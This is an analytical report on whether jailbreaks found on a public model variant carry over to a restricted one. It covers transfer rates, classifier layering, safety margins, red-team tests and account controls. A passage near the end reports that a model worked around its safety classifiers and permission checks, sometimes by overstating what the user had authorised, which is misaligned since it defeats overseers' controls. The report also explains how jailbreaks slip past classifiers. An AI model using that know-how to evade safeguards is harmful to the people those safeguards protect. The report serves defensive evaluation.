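The authors' own defence did much better. Before fine-tuning, the developer secretly rearranges the original model's internal parameters without changing its answers, so fine-tuning starts from a layout the attacker has not studied. Transfer fell from 67–89% to 18–31%. The defence depends on keeping the new layout secret, and the authors acknowledge that someone with access to the protected model could approximate that layout.

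Jailbreaks usually transferred best from the model the target was built on, but those developed on an unrelated model also often succeeded more than 60% of the time. This agrees with the research on ordinary exam questions, where a shared base model increased the overlap in errors but accounted for only part of it.

These rates are a rough guide at best to a pair such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber. The attackers had the original model's weights, so the rates may be too high. But the fine-tuning was for general tasks, and training meant to make a restricted variant more willing to do security work could weaken its refusals and let more jailbreaks carry over from the public variant. The study also didn't test external classifiers. On a commercial service, these could block a transferred jailbreak, or they could fail in the same way on both variants if both run the same ones.

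### Successive generations of one model line

Successive versions of a model share a developer and often much of their training data, but the developer has had time between releases to respond to known jailbreaks. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and other flaws in AI systems, runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many worked on three Anthropic models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

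Of the 130 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7, at most 91 (70%) also worked on Opus 4.8. Of the 91 that worked on Opus 4.8, at most 11 (12%) also worked on Fable 5, if 0DIN finished running the catalogue on that model. But Hall calls 11 a minimum because the June suspension cut the testing short. The post does not give the size of the catalogue, so success rates cannot be calculated, and it does not define what counts as a working jailbreak.

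FAR.AI also tested Opus 4.8 and found no universal jailbreak among its 1,500, while 0DIN counted 91 that worked. The missing definition matters a great deal here because 0DIN's total presumably includes jailbreaks that unlock only a narrow task or mild misbehaviour, which are little evidence that a reserved capability is exposed.

Tests that use a catalogue of old jailbreaks also tend to make new models look safer than they are. Each jailbreak in the catalogue worked on some earlier model, and the developer may since have trained against it. Nobody has yet had time to find the jailbreaks that work only on the new model. Hall expected the count for Fable 5 to rise once 0DIN's researchers could work on it again. 0DIN sells a scanner that runs such tests, and its business depends on jailbreaks existing. It therefore has a reason to stress that 11 still worked, but no obvious reason to exaggerate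 Anthropic's progress.

Other evidence supports this. In the earlier study by Zou and colleagues, the same jailbreaks worked on 47.9% of requests to Claude 1 and 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. *aiXamine* (2026) scores resistance to three sets of jailbreaks, on a scale where 100 is best. One set, PAIR, adapts its attack to the target model's answers.

| Model | Overall score | Score against the adaptive attack |
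|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 70.5 | 41 |
| Claude 4.5 | 98.5 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 75 |
| Grok 3 | 47.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 73.2 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 | 78.1 | 38 |

Every newer model in the table is more resistant than its predecessor, and developers' models differ much more against the adaptive attack than against the fixed ones. Grok 4.1 scored above 97 on both fixed sets but only 38 on the adaptive one. A test of fixed jailbreaks can make two models look equally safe when a persistent attacker would find one far easier to jailbreak.

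FAR.AI's tester found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. The developer seems to have strengthened the safeguards for biology and left the rest much as they were. Improvement between generations probably depends more on the safeguards a developer adds than on how much the weights change.

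The generational figures are limited evidence about how jailbreaks carry between a public and a restricted variant. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 differ in both weights and classifiers, and the drop from 91 to 11 doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on the same day with the same weights, so Mythos 5 did not benefit from an extra round of repairs. The generational data gives no reason to think Mythos 5 would resist jailbreaks that work on Fable 5.

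### An experiment on a public and restricted pair

No study cited here tested the same jailbreaks on both the public and restricted variants of a model. FAR.AI tested only public models, and 0DIN published no count for Mythos 5. Outside researchers rarely have access to a restricted variant, so a developer or a government institute would probably have to run the test. The design below would measure how far jailbreaks carry from one variant to the other in any such pair.

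Testers would need the two variants as their users receive them, plus the developer's previous public model and another company's public model for comparison. Without the comparisons, a transfer rate of 60% would be hard to interpret, because jailbreaks may transfer that often between unrelated models. The developer should also supply the public variant with its classifiers switched off, so that testers can tell whether the classifiers or refusal training blocked a jailbreak.

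The requests fall into groups according to what each variant is supposed to do with them.

| Requests | Public variant | Restricted variant | What a successful jailbreak shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly criminal tasks | Should refuse | Should refuse | Transfer, if it works on both |
| Tasks in a domain where both keep their safeguards, such as biology for a cyber partner | Should refuse | Should refuse | Transfer, if it works on both |
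| Tasks that use the reserved capability | Should refuse or fall back | Should help | Leakage from the public variant |

Only the first two groups can measure transfer. The third measures how much of the reserved capability a jailbreak releases. On the Firefox exploit test, for example, the success rates were 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 8.8% for Opus 4.8, the fallback model. If a jailbroken Fable 5 succeeded in 48.6%, it would have released half of the difference:

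(48.6 − 8.8) / (88.4 − 8.8) = 0.5

Such a measure is needed because a jailbreak may make the model less competent. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so older estimates may understate the risk for a model like Fable.

The jailbreaks should come from three sources. One team would search for them on the public variant and a second team on the restricted variant, with equal time and no contact between the teams. The third source would be jailbreaks developed on neither variant, such as FAR.AI's 1,500. Searching on both variants avoids the bias from testing order described earlier.

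Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so a jailbreak may pass the threshold once and miss it the next time. The testers should therefore run each jailbreak a second time on the variant where they found it. Suppose 100 jailbreaks pass on the public variant, 85 of them pass again in the repeat, and 80 pass on the restricted variant. The success rate on the restricted variant is then only 5 percentage points lower than in the repeat on the public variant, so almost all of the reproducible success transferred. The repeat also removes the bias that arises because testers select jailbreaks that succeeded the first time, some of them by luck.

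The testers could adopt FAR.AI's threshold of 75% of a domain's requests, which would make the results comparable with the leaderboard. They should also publish each jailbreak's average success rate. A jailbreak that works on 76% of requests on one variant and 74% on the other has transferred almost perfectly, but it would count as a failure to transfer under a 75% threshold.

Estimating a transfer rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 96 distinct jailbreaks if the true rate is near 50%. With 43 jailbreaks, the margin is 15 points. Rewordings of one idea should not count as distinct. In their cost estimates, Timm and colleagues discounted jailbreaks according to the share of techniques they have in common. Under their formula, a set of 100 jailbreaks counts as fewer than five if every pair has an overlap of 0.2. That is probably too severe for a transfer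 test, since two jailbreaks that share a technique can still work on different models. A reasonable compromise would be to group the jailbreaks by main idea before testing and to report results by group and in total.

After the fixed test, the testers should try to repair the jailbreaks that failed to transfer. The 30-second adjustments in the 2023 study show how much a fixed test can miss. The testers should record how long each repair takes and compare it with the time needed to find a new jailbreak from scratch. If a jailbreak of the restricted variant takes 40 hours to find but only four to adapt from the public variant, knowing the public one saves an attacker 90% of the time, even if the fixed test showed no transfer.

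Both variants would have to stay unchanged during the test, or the testers would have to run them side by side. Otherwise a jailbreak blocked by a patch between the two runs would look like one that failed to transfer. FAR.AI tested some models two weeks apart, which matters little for comparing developers but could spoil a comparison between variants that share their weights and differ only in safeguards.

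A jailbreak that gets a plainly criminal cyber request past all of Fable's safeguards should nearly always work on Mythos for cyber partners, because both variants share the same refusal training and Mythos for cyber partners lacks the cyber classifiers. Fable's classifiers would stop some jailbreaks found on Mythos, since those only had to overcome refusal training. If many jailbreaks of Fable failed on Mythos, the likely reasons would be different standing instructions or a safeguard that Anthropic has not described.

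The outcome is much less certain for a fine-tuned pair. *One Leak Away* reported average transfer of 22% or 76%, depending on the attack, but in neither case were the attackers limited to a commercial service. Testing a fine-tuned pair would therefore be more informative, particularly if the testers compared several stages of fine-tuning to see how fast transfer declines.

The testers could publish the counts without publishing any jailbreak. FAR.AI set a precedent by removing operational details from its public report and offering the full version to developers, governments and established researchers. For each variant and each group of requests, the public would need to know how many jailbreaks the testers tried, how many worked on one or both variants, what the repeat run found and which safeguard stopped each jailbreak that failed.

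Even a small transfer test would be a start. If 0DIN had been able to try its 11 jailbreaks on Mythos 5 and all 11 had worked, the 95% confidence interval for the transfer rate would have run from about 72% to 100%. If only five or six had worked, the interval would have extended about 30 points on either side of the observed rate, which is too wide to distinguish a closely linked pair from two unrelated models.

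## Classifiers and monitoring across the two variants

Fable and Mythos can respond differently to the same cybersecurity request because Fable runs classifiers that Anthropic turns off for some Mythos users. Whether a jailbreak affects both variants therefore depends on which safeguard it defeats and where Anthropic runs it.

### One request on each variant

Suppose someone asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a known flaw in a media player. The probe, which screens all traffic, flags the request, and the second-stage classifier confirms it is dangerous. A user of the Claude apps then gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable, with a notice. A program connected to Fable gets a refusal unless its developer has opted in to fallback.

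Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards and may also refuse, but its safeguards stopped Anthropic's automated attacker far less often than Fable 5's did. Fallback therefore moves a blocked attacker to a model that is less likely to stop them but much worse at writing exploits. The notice also reveals that a classifier fired, which helps anyone trying different wordings.

In long tasks, the classifiers may not block the model until many turns in. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get towards a working exploit, in 410 runs of up to 300 turns each. The safeguards flagged 407 runs, after 27 turns on average. The turns before the flag probably produced little of use, since Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on its cyber evaluations. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in these tests.

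Anthropic then keeps the exchange for 30 days, even if the customer reached Fable through another company's cloud platform. Reviewers can use the records to find false alarms as well as misuse. Anthropic promised to log every time an employee looks at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. Those were the terms in June, but some details may have changed. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* that version 5.1 came with new privacy safeguards.

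When a Glasswing partner sends the same request to Mythos 5, it reaches the same weights but no cyber classifier blocks it, so the partner gets the exploit. Refusal training still applies, but it rarely prevents this kind of work, as the 88.4% success rate on the Firefox test shows.

Some safeguards still apply to a cyber partner. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and it lists real-time classifiers and controls on exemptions among its protections for the model. It also says its older classifiers against such weapons run on all its recent frontier models. A classifier would therefore probably screen a cyber partner's request for help with a pathogen. The 30-day retention rule also covers Mythos by name.

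Anthropic is less clear about plainly criminal cyber requests. The 5.1 system card says that Anthropic's cyber classifiers should catch prohibited uses, such as ransomware, plus risky professional work "at general access". This suggests that vetted users may do the professional work but that a classifier would still block ransomware. However, the card also says that tests with all safeguards off reflect what people with cyber access to Mythos receive. If that is literally true, refusal training and later review are the only protections against ransomware requests from those users.

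Later review is also harder on Mythos, because a request for an exploit is a warning sign on an ordinary account but normal work for a security team. Reviewers would need other evidence of misuse, such as an attack on software that the partner has no reason to test.

### Four categories and a safety margin

Many cybersecurity tasks are *dual use*, meaning that attackers and defenders both need them. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

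| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
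| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The distinction between the two dual-use categories is hard to apply. Whether a search for vulnerabilities is high-risk depends on how difficult the flaws are for other models to find. Nobody knows that before the search, so a classifier that has only the request and the code must estimate it.

Anthropic handles this uncertainty with a *safety margin*, a range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers still block. The margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests.

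The margin also weakens some jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores how dangerous requests are from 0 to 100, and those scoring 60 or more are harmful. The developer blocks everything scoring 30 or more, so the margin runs from 30 to 60. A jailbreak that lowers every score by 20 points would let through a routine search for flaws, which drops from 45 to 25. The classifier would still block a request for a working exploit, which drops from 90 to 70. Without the margin, the same jailbreak would let through every harmful request that originally scored between 60 and 80.

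Real jailbreaks may lower some scores more than others. One tailored to a single harmful task might lower that task's score by 70 points and leave the rest unchanged, so a 30-point margin would not stop it. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the margin or slightly beyond it. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor, including the one that led to the suspension.

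The margin makes the model less useful to legitimate users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% if refusals count as failures, which implies that it refused roughly two in five questions. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable handled itself and 17.6% for those diverted to Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, whereas at launch they fired in under 5% of ordinary sessions.

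Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that the updated classifier blocks many fewer harmless biology requests than the launch version did.

### Tests of version 5

Anthropic and outside testers attacked the cyber safeguards in several ways before the June launch. Several of the tests used Opus 4.8 with safeguards much like Fable's.

| Test | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
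|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Single answers, then sometimes several steps of agent work |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of short tasks completed |
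| Public jailbreak techniques | Fable 5 | Single requests, with and without 30 techniques | No harmful answers |
| 10a Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |

The launch announcement cited over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing that found no universal jailbreak. According to the system card, that estimate comes from the public competition, in which participants attacked Opus 4.8. The competition used the same second-stage classifier as Fable but a different probe, so the result is better evidence about the second stage than about Fable's probe.

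If universal jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours means, with 95% confidence, that participants like these would need more than about 330 hours on average to find one. A more skilled or better equipped attacker could be much faster. Participants could write the model's standing instructions and use other AI models, as long as the target model did the main intellectual work. They could not automate attacks through the API (the interface for connecting software to a model), and they could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Participants in the private competition could not do either of these things, and Anthropic's checks on participants kept that competition small.

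The automated attacker could restart or go back after a block. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would come from the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Most of the tasks were simple, and some required only encrypting files on a remote server. The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker could complete a whole intrusion.

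In the test of public techniques, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, and it complied with none. The UK institute developed a working jailbreak for single questions within hours. The results probably differed because the institute developed its own attack, while Anthropic could train its classifiers against techniques that were already public. A perfect score against known jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

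Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The institute made its partial progress in about that time. It warned against comparing Fable with other models on the basis of that speed, because it had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. Even so, Anthropic's standard allows for a determined expert team to succeed within about a week.

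### Changes in versions 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 now allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic reports that, as a result, it blocks defensive searches less often than Fable 5 did and about as often as Opus 5. Its classifiers still flagged every example in a test set of harmful cyber requests.

The new policy also changed what counts as a jailbreak. Getting Fable 5 to find flaws in source code could count as a bypass in June, but from September it was ordinary use. A fall in reported jailbreaks between the two versions could therefore come partly from the policy, even if attackers were just as successful.

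Anthropic repeated the automated attack after adding seven tasks and removing two. It did eight runs per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Two outside testers also tried to get harmful information. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts without obtaining anything an attacker could use. Gray Swan, which also ran the bug bounties, had an automated attacker ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

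Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed all 11 and concluded that Fable had supplied only help that the policy allows. In four of them, the testers still got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

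Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, but it reports no test of this. If Anthropic is right, the four cases gave an attacker little advantage. If it is wrong, Fable contributed to an exploit while its classifiers worked as intended. A classifier that examines one conversation at a time is poorly suited to detecting such a contribution, so the 30-day records are more important.

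*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Both statements can be true if the classifiers have become better at recognising harmless requests. If Anthropic had instead raised the blocking threshold, weaker jailbreaks would be enough to get past the classifiers. Testing Fable 5.1 and 5.2 with the same jailbreaks could distinguish these explanations, but block counts cannot.

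### Do the classifiers fail independently of refusal training?

Anthropic describes its safeguards as defence in depth, in which no layer is perfect but the layers together make the model very difficult to misuse. The combination is strongest when the layers fail on different requests. Refusal training and the cyber classifiers share several features that could make them fail on the same requests.

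Refusal training and the probe have the same developer, so a misjudgement at Anthropic about which requests are dangerous could weaken both. They also depend on the same model, because the probe reads the activations of the model it protects. A jailbreak that makes an attack look like ordinary debugging to the main model might get past both. But if a jailbreak stops the model from refusing while the model's activations still reveal the subject of the request, the probe can catch what refusal training missed. Anthropic does not name the base model of the second-stage classifier. If it is a Claude model, the classifier may miss some of the same attacks as the main model.

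The training data may be another link. Anthropic modelled the system on its *constitutional classifiers*, named after a written set of rules about what to allow and block. To train the cyber version, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks from its automated attackers over several rounds. At least one of those attackers is a version of Opus 4.7, so attacks that Claude models rarely produce could be missing from both the training data and the automated tests. Anthropic does not say whether refusal training used the same exchanges.

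Language models also graded some of the test data. For 5.1, Anthropic used one to decide which sampled sessions were purely defensive. If the grader and the classifier misjudge the same sessions, the results will look better than they should.

The classifier's second stage examines only the traffic that the probe passes on, so a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. If the probe misses 5% of harmful requests and the second stage wrongly clears 5% of the rest, the system misses 5% + 95% × 5% = 9.75%. If both stages checked every request, either could block it, and their errors were independent, the system would miss 0.25%. The second stage mainly reduces false alarms, and running it only on traffic from the probe spares Anthropic the cost of running a language model on every request.

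Results in the version 5 system card allow a rough check on whether the classifiers make up for failures of refusal training. Anthropic sent the same harmful single-turn requests, covering 16 policy areas, to Mythos 5 without classifiers and to Fable 5 with them. Mythos failed to respond safely to 2.91% of the requests and Fable to 3.06%, a difference within the margin of error. If the classifiers had caught half of the model's failures, Fable's rate would have been about 1.5%.

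The new classifiers probably did not cover every subject in the test. They target cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation and AI development, but the test also included subjects such as self-harm and violent extremism, where refusal training has no classifier to back it up. The classifiers may instead have caught some requests that Opus 4.8, answering in Fable's place, also failed on. In either case, the result concerns harmful requests in general and is weak evidence about cybersecurity alone.

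The automated attack is more relevant to cybersecurity. Let *r* be the share of tasks on which the attacker can get past refusal training, and *c* the smaller share on which it can get past the classifiers. If the two layers fail independently, the attacker gets past both on *r* × *c* of the tasks. If refusal training fails whenever the classifiers do, that share rises to *c*, which is 1/*r* times as large.

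Dependence can make an attacker's success up to five times as likely when refusal training fails on 20% of tasks, as in the earlier fault-tree example, but at most 25% more likely when it fails on 80%. Anthropic's attacker completed most of the tasks against Opus 4.6, which has refusal training but no classifiers that block cyber requests. If Fable's refusal training is about as strong, *r* is above 0.5 and even complete dependence would less than double the attacker's success. Nearly all the protection against a persistent attacker therefore comes from the classifiers, and their strength matters much more than their independence from refusal training.

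Measuring the dependence directly would require attacks on a helpful-only version of Fable with the classifiers on, and on the normal version with the classifiers off and with them on. Suppose the attacker beats refusal training alone on 80% of tasks and the classifiers alone on 6%. The attacker would beat both on 4.8% of tasks if the two layers failed independently, and on 6% if their failures were fully dependent. To distinguish 4.8% from 6% reliably, Anthropic would need about 5,600 attempts with the classifiers alone and as many with both layers. The probe would also have to work equally well on the helpful-only version, whose weights and activations are slightly different.

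The main model can cause a classifier to fail. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and related behaviour, in which the model was trying to finish the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The cases are too few to weaken the classifiers much in ordinary use, but they mean that a more capable model could make its own safeguards less reliable. A calculation that treats the model and its classifiers as separate layers would miss this effect.

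### Classifiers on one variant or on both

A classifier that runs only on the public variant can fail only there. For example, a jailbreak that defeats Fable's cyber classifiers defeats no safeguard on a Glasswing partner's Mythos, because the partner's requests do not go through those classifiers.

A classifier that guards both variants can fail on both. The cyber classifiers guard Fable and the biology researchers' version of Mythos, and the probe reads the same activations on each if the text and standing instructions are identical. The older classifiers against chemical and biological weapons similarly guard both Fable and the cyber partners' version of Mythos.

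This affects how testers should count failures. A transfer rate should include only jailbreaks of safeguards that both variants run. Suppose testers find ten jailbreaks of Fable's cyber classifiers and four of the older weapons classifiers, and all four weapons jailbreaks also work on the cyber partners' Mythos. The transfer rate for the shared safeguards is four out of four. Including the ten cyber jailbreaks would lower the rate to 29% and make the variants look well separated, even though those ten had no corresponding safeguard to defeat on Mythos.

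Correlated failures can extend beyond the pair. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes that model's cyber safeguards as matching Fable 5's, except that Opus 5 allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code. A gap or mistake in the shared training data could therefore weaken Opus 5's safeguards as well, although its probe has to be fitted to a different model. Improving the data can also help all these models.

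Removing a classifier from the restricted variant prevents a shared failure only by leaving that variant unprotected. If an intruder has a 1% chance of getting into a partner's account and Mythos has no cyber classifier, the chance of obtaining an exploit that way is also about 1%. Adding a classifier that intruders can defeat 10% of the time lowers that chance to 0.1% if having a jailbreak is unrelated to having a stolen account. The chance returns to 1% only if every intruder has a working jailbreak from Fable. Even a classifier that fails on both variants whenever it fails on one is therefore at least as safe as no classifier, but it would also block some of the work the partner was given access to do.

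## Identity checks and account controls on the restricted variant

Where Mythos runs without cyber classifiers, its main protection is control over who can send it requests (the access-control branch of the fault tree).

### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, in over fifteen countries. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

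Until October, a separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models only. Anthropic merged the two programmes on 6 October and created three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The table is based on Anthropic's current help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
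|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

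Glasswing members move into Specialized Access and need no new approval for current models. Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, but the cyber safeguards differ by tier. The help page does not list total membership. Defense Access has no default limit on users and a two-day target, so it could grow far larger than Glasswing was.

### Checking the applicant and the purpose

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

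For Red Team Access, an in-house team must also show that its organisation has a security programme, for example with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty at least a year old. The team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and give evidence of its skill. An established testing firm needs only one piece of evidence, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation with the US government, and applicants must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

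These checks are better at establishing identity and competence than intent. Requiring ID and selfies makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. Companies that distil Claude do this with thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The checks do much less to stop a real security professional who lies about why they want access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's identity and use-case checks will not prevent all misuse.

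Anthropic also relies partly on applicant organisations' word that they have the required security controls, which for the two higher tiers include background checks on staff. The software can enforce some controls, such as a ban on certain credentials, but it can't verify that an employer has done background checks.

### What approval unlocks

The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards. Anthropic says its safeguards in other domains, such as research biology, apply in every tier, which its June announcement had only implied. The Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research and keeps the others. In September Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, but it did not say how many there were or what the criteria were. By November life scientists could apply for access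 to Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and several other uses in every tier, even for members approved for cybersecurity work. It also warns that members may still face refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work. Some cyber classifiers therefore still seem to run for members, whereas Anthropic described the safeguards as lifted for Glasswing partners in June.

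An intruder who wants an exploit from a Defense account may therefore still need a jailbreak. If the classifiers on that account block less than Fable's do, a jailbreak that fails on Fable could work there. This gives the intruder a reason to combine a stolen account with a jailbreak.

### Credentials, logs and removal

On most products, an administrator has to assign the approved access to a role or a workspace (a separate area within the organisation's account) before it takes effect. In Anthropic's developer console, administrators count toward the user limit, and exceeding the limit suspends the access in every workspace until the organisation is back within it.

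The login rules are meant to make stolen credentials useless quickly. An API key is a string of characters that identifies an account when software connects to the model, and anyone who copies it can use it. Until 15 December 2026, Defense members may use keys that expire within seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average. After that date, Anthropic allows no API keys in the Defense tier, and software will get short-lived credentials by proving which system it runs on. Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant login, which uses credentials that a fake login page can't capture. The two higher tiers also require organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

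Anthropic normally retains members' data to look for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme with zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which the customer stores the data in its own cloud and automated monitoring runs on it there. By default, the customer also does any human review. Customer review works well against an outsider who has stolen an employee's account, since the employer wants to catch them, but it works badly if the organisation itself is dishonest, because the people reviewing the warnings would be the ones who caused them.

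Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. A member who loses access keeps every exploit the model has already written for them.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak. Its safeguards depend on the member's tier and the model, as this selection from OpenAI's help page shows.

| Model | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
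|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

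Members of OpenAI's lower tier get reduced refusals on older models but not on the newest ones. Anthropic includes its newest Mythos in every tier and varies the safeguards by tier. OpenAI's approach limits what someone can do with a stolen Blue account, but it also means many defenders have to use previous-generation models for work that the newest ones refuse.

Reduced refusals are off by default. An administrator enables them for particular users or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must then switch them on. The switch doesn't stop a thief who controls the account, but it makes an organisation less likely to expose the capability to its own customers by accident. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must also come from a network address the organisation has listed in advance, so a copied key alone doesn't give access.

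Individuals can apply only for Blue. They go through a government ID check and, since 1 September, have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and says buying a contract does not guarantee access.

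### Access through Claude Security

Enterprise customers can benefit from Mythos 5.2 without joining the cyber programme, because Claude Security runs on it. After an administrator enables the product, a user chooses a code repository to scan and gets a list of vulnerabilities, each with a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. If the user works on the fix interactively, the product switches to the models the organisation already has.

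Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only specific outputs. The argument is sound for exploits, because Claude Security gives users no place to ask for one and isn't designed to return one.

The product has less control over how people use its findings. A list of flaws helps an attacker as well as the owner of the code. Anthropic intends the scans for code that customers own, but anyone can copy an open-source project into their own repository. They could then give a finding to another model and ask it to write an exploit. The user also supplies the code that Mythos reads, and could try to influence the model through it.

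Anyone can already use Fable, which has the same weights, to search source code for vulnerabilities, so the added exposure is probably small. An attacker gains from the scan only where Fable's safeguards would have blocked the search or where the product organises the search better.

Members of the cyber programme can build similar services for their own customers if Anthropic approves each one. Anthropic accepts services in which the member's staff operate the model, and defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products whose users can prompt the model. OpenAI bars all customer-facing use under Daybreak and refers companies that want to offer this to a separate partner programme.

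### How access control fails

*Stolen credentials* become more likely as the number of approved users grows. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose each user has a 0.1% chance per year of having working credentials stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft a year is then 2.5% for an organisation with 25 users, 7.2% for one with 75, and over 99% across 200 organisations with 25 users each. Even if better logins cut each user's risk twentyfold, the chance across those 200 organisations would still be 22%. A large programme should therefore expect some thefts, and the harm will depend on how quickly someone notices them.

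A dishonest member has already passed the checks and can make misuse look like ordinary work. A careless member can leak the model's findings without losing control of an account. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). A stolen report describing an unrepaired flaw may be as useful to an attacker as access to Mythos.

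Outsiders reached Mythos Preview in April, reportedly through a contractor's systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. They had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates the first access to the day Anthropic announced Glasswing.

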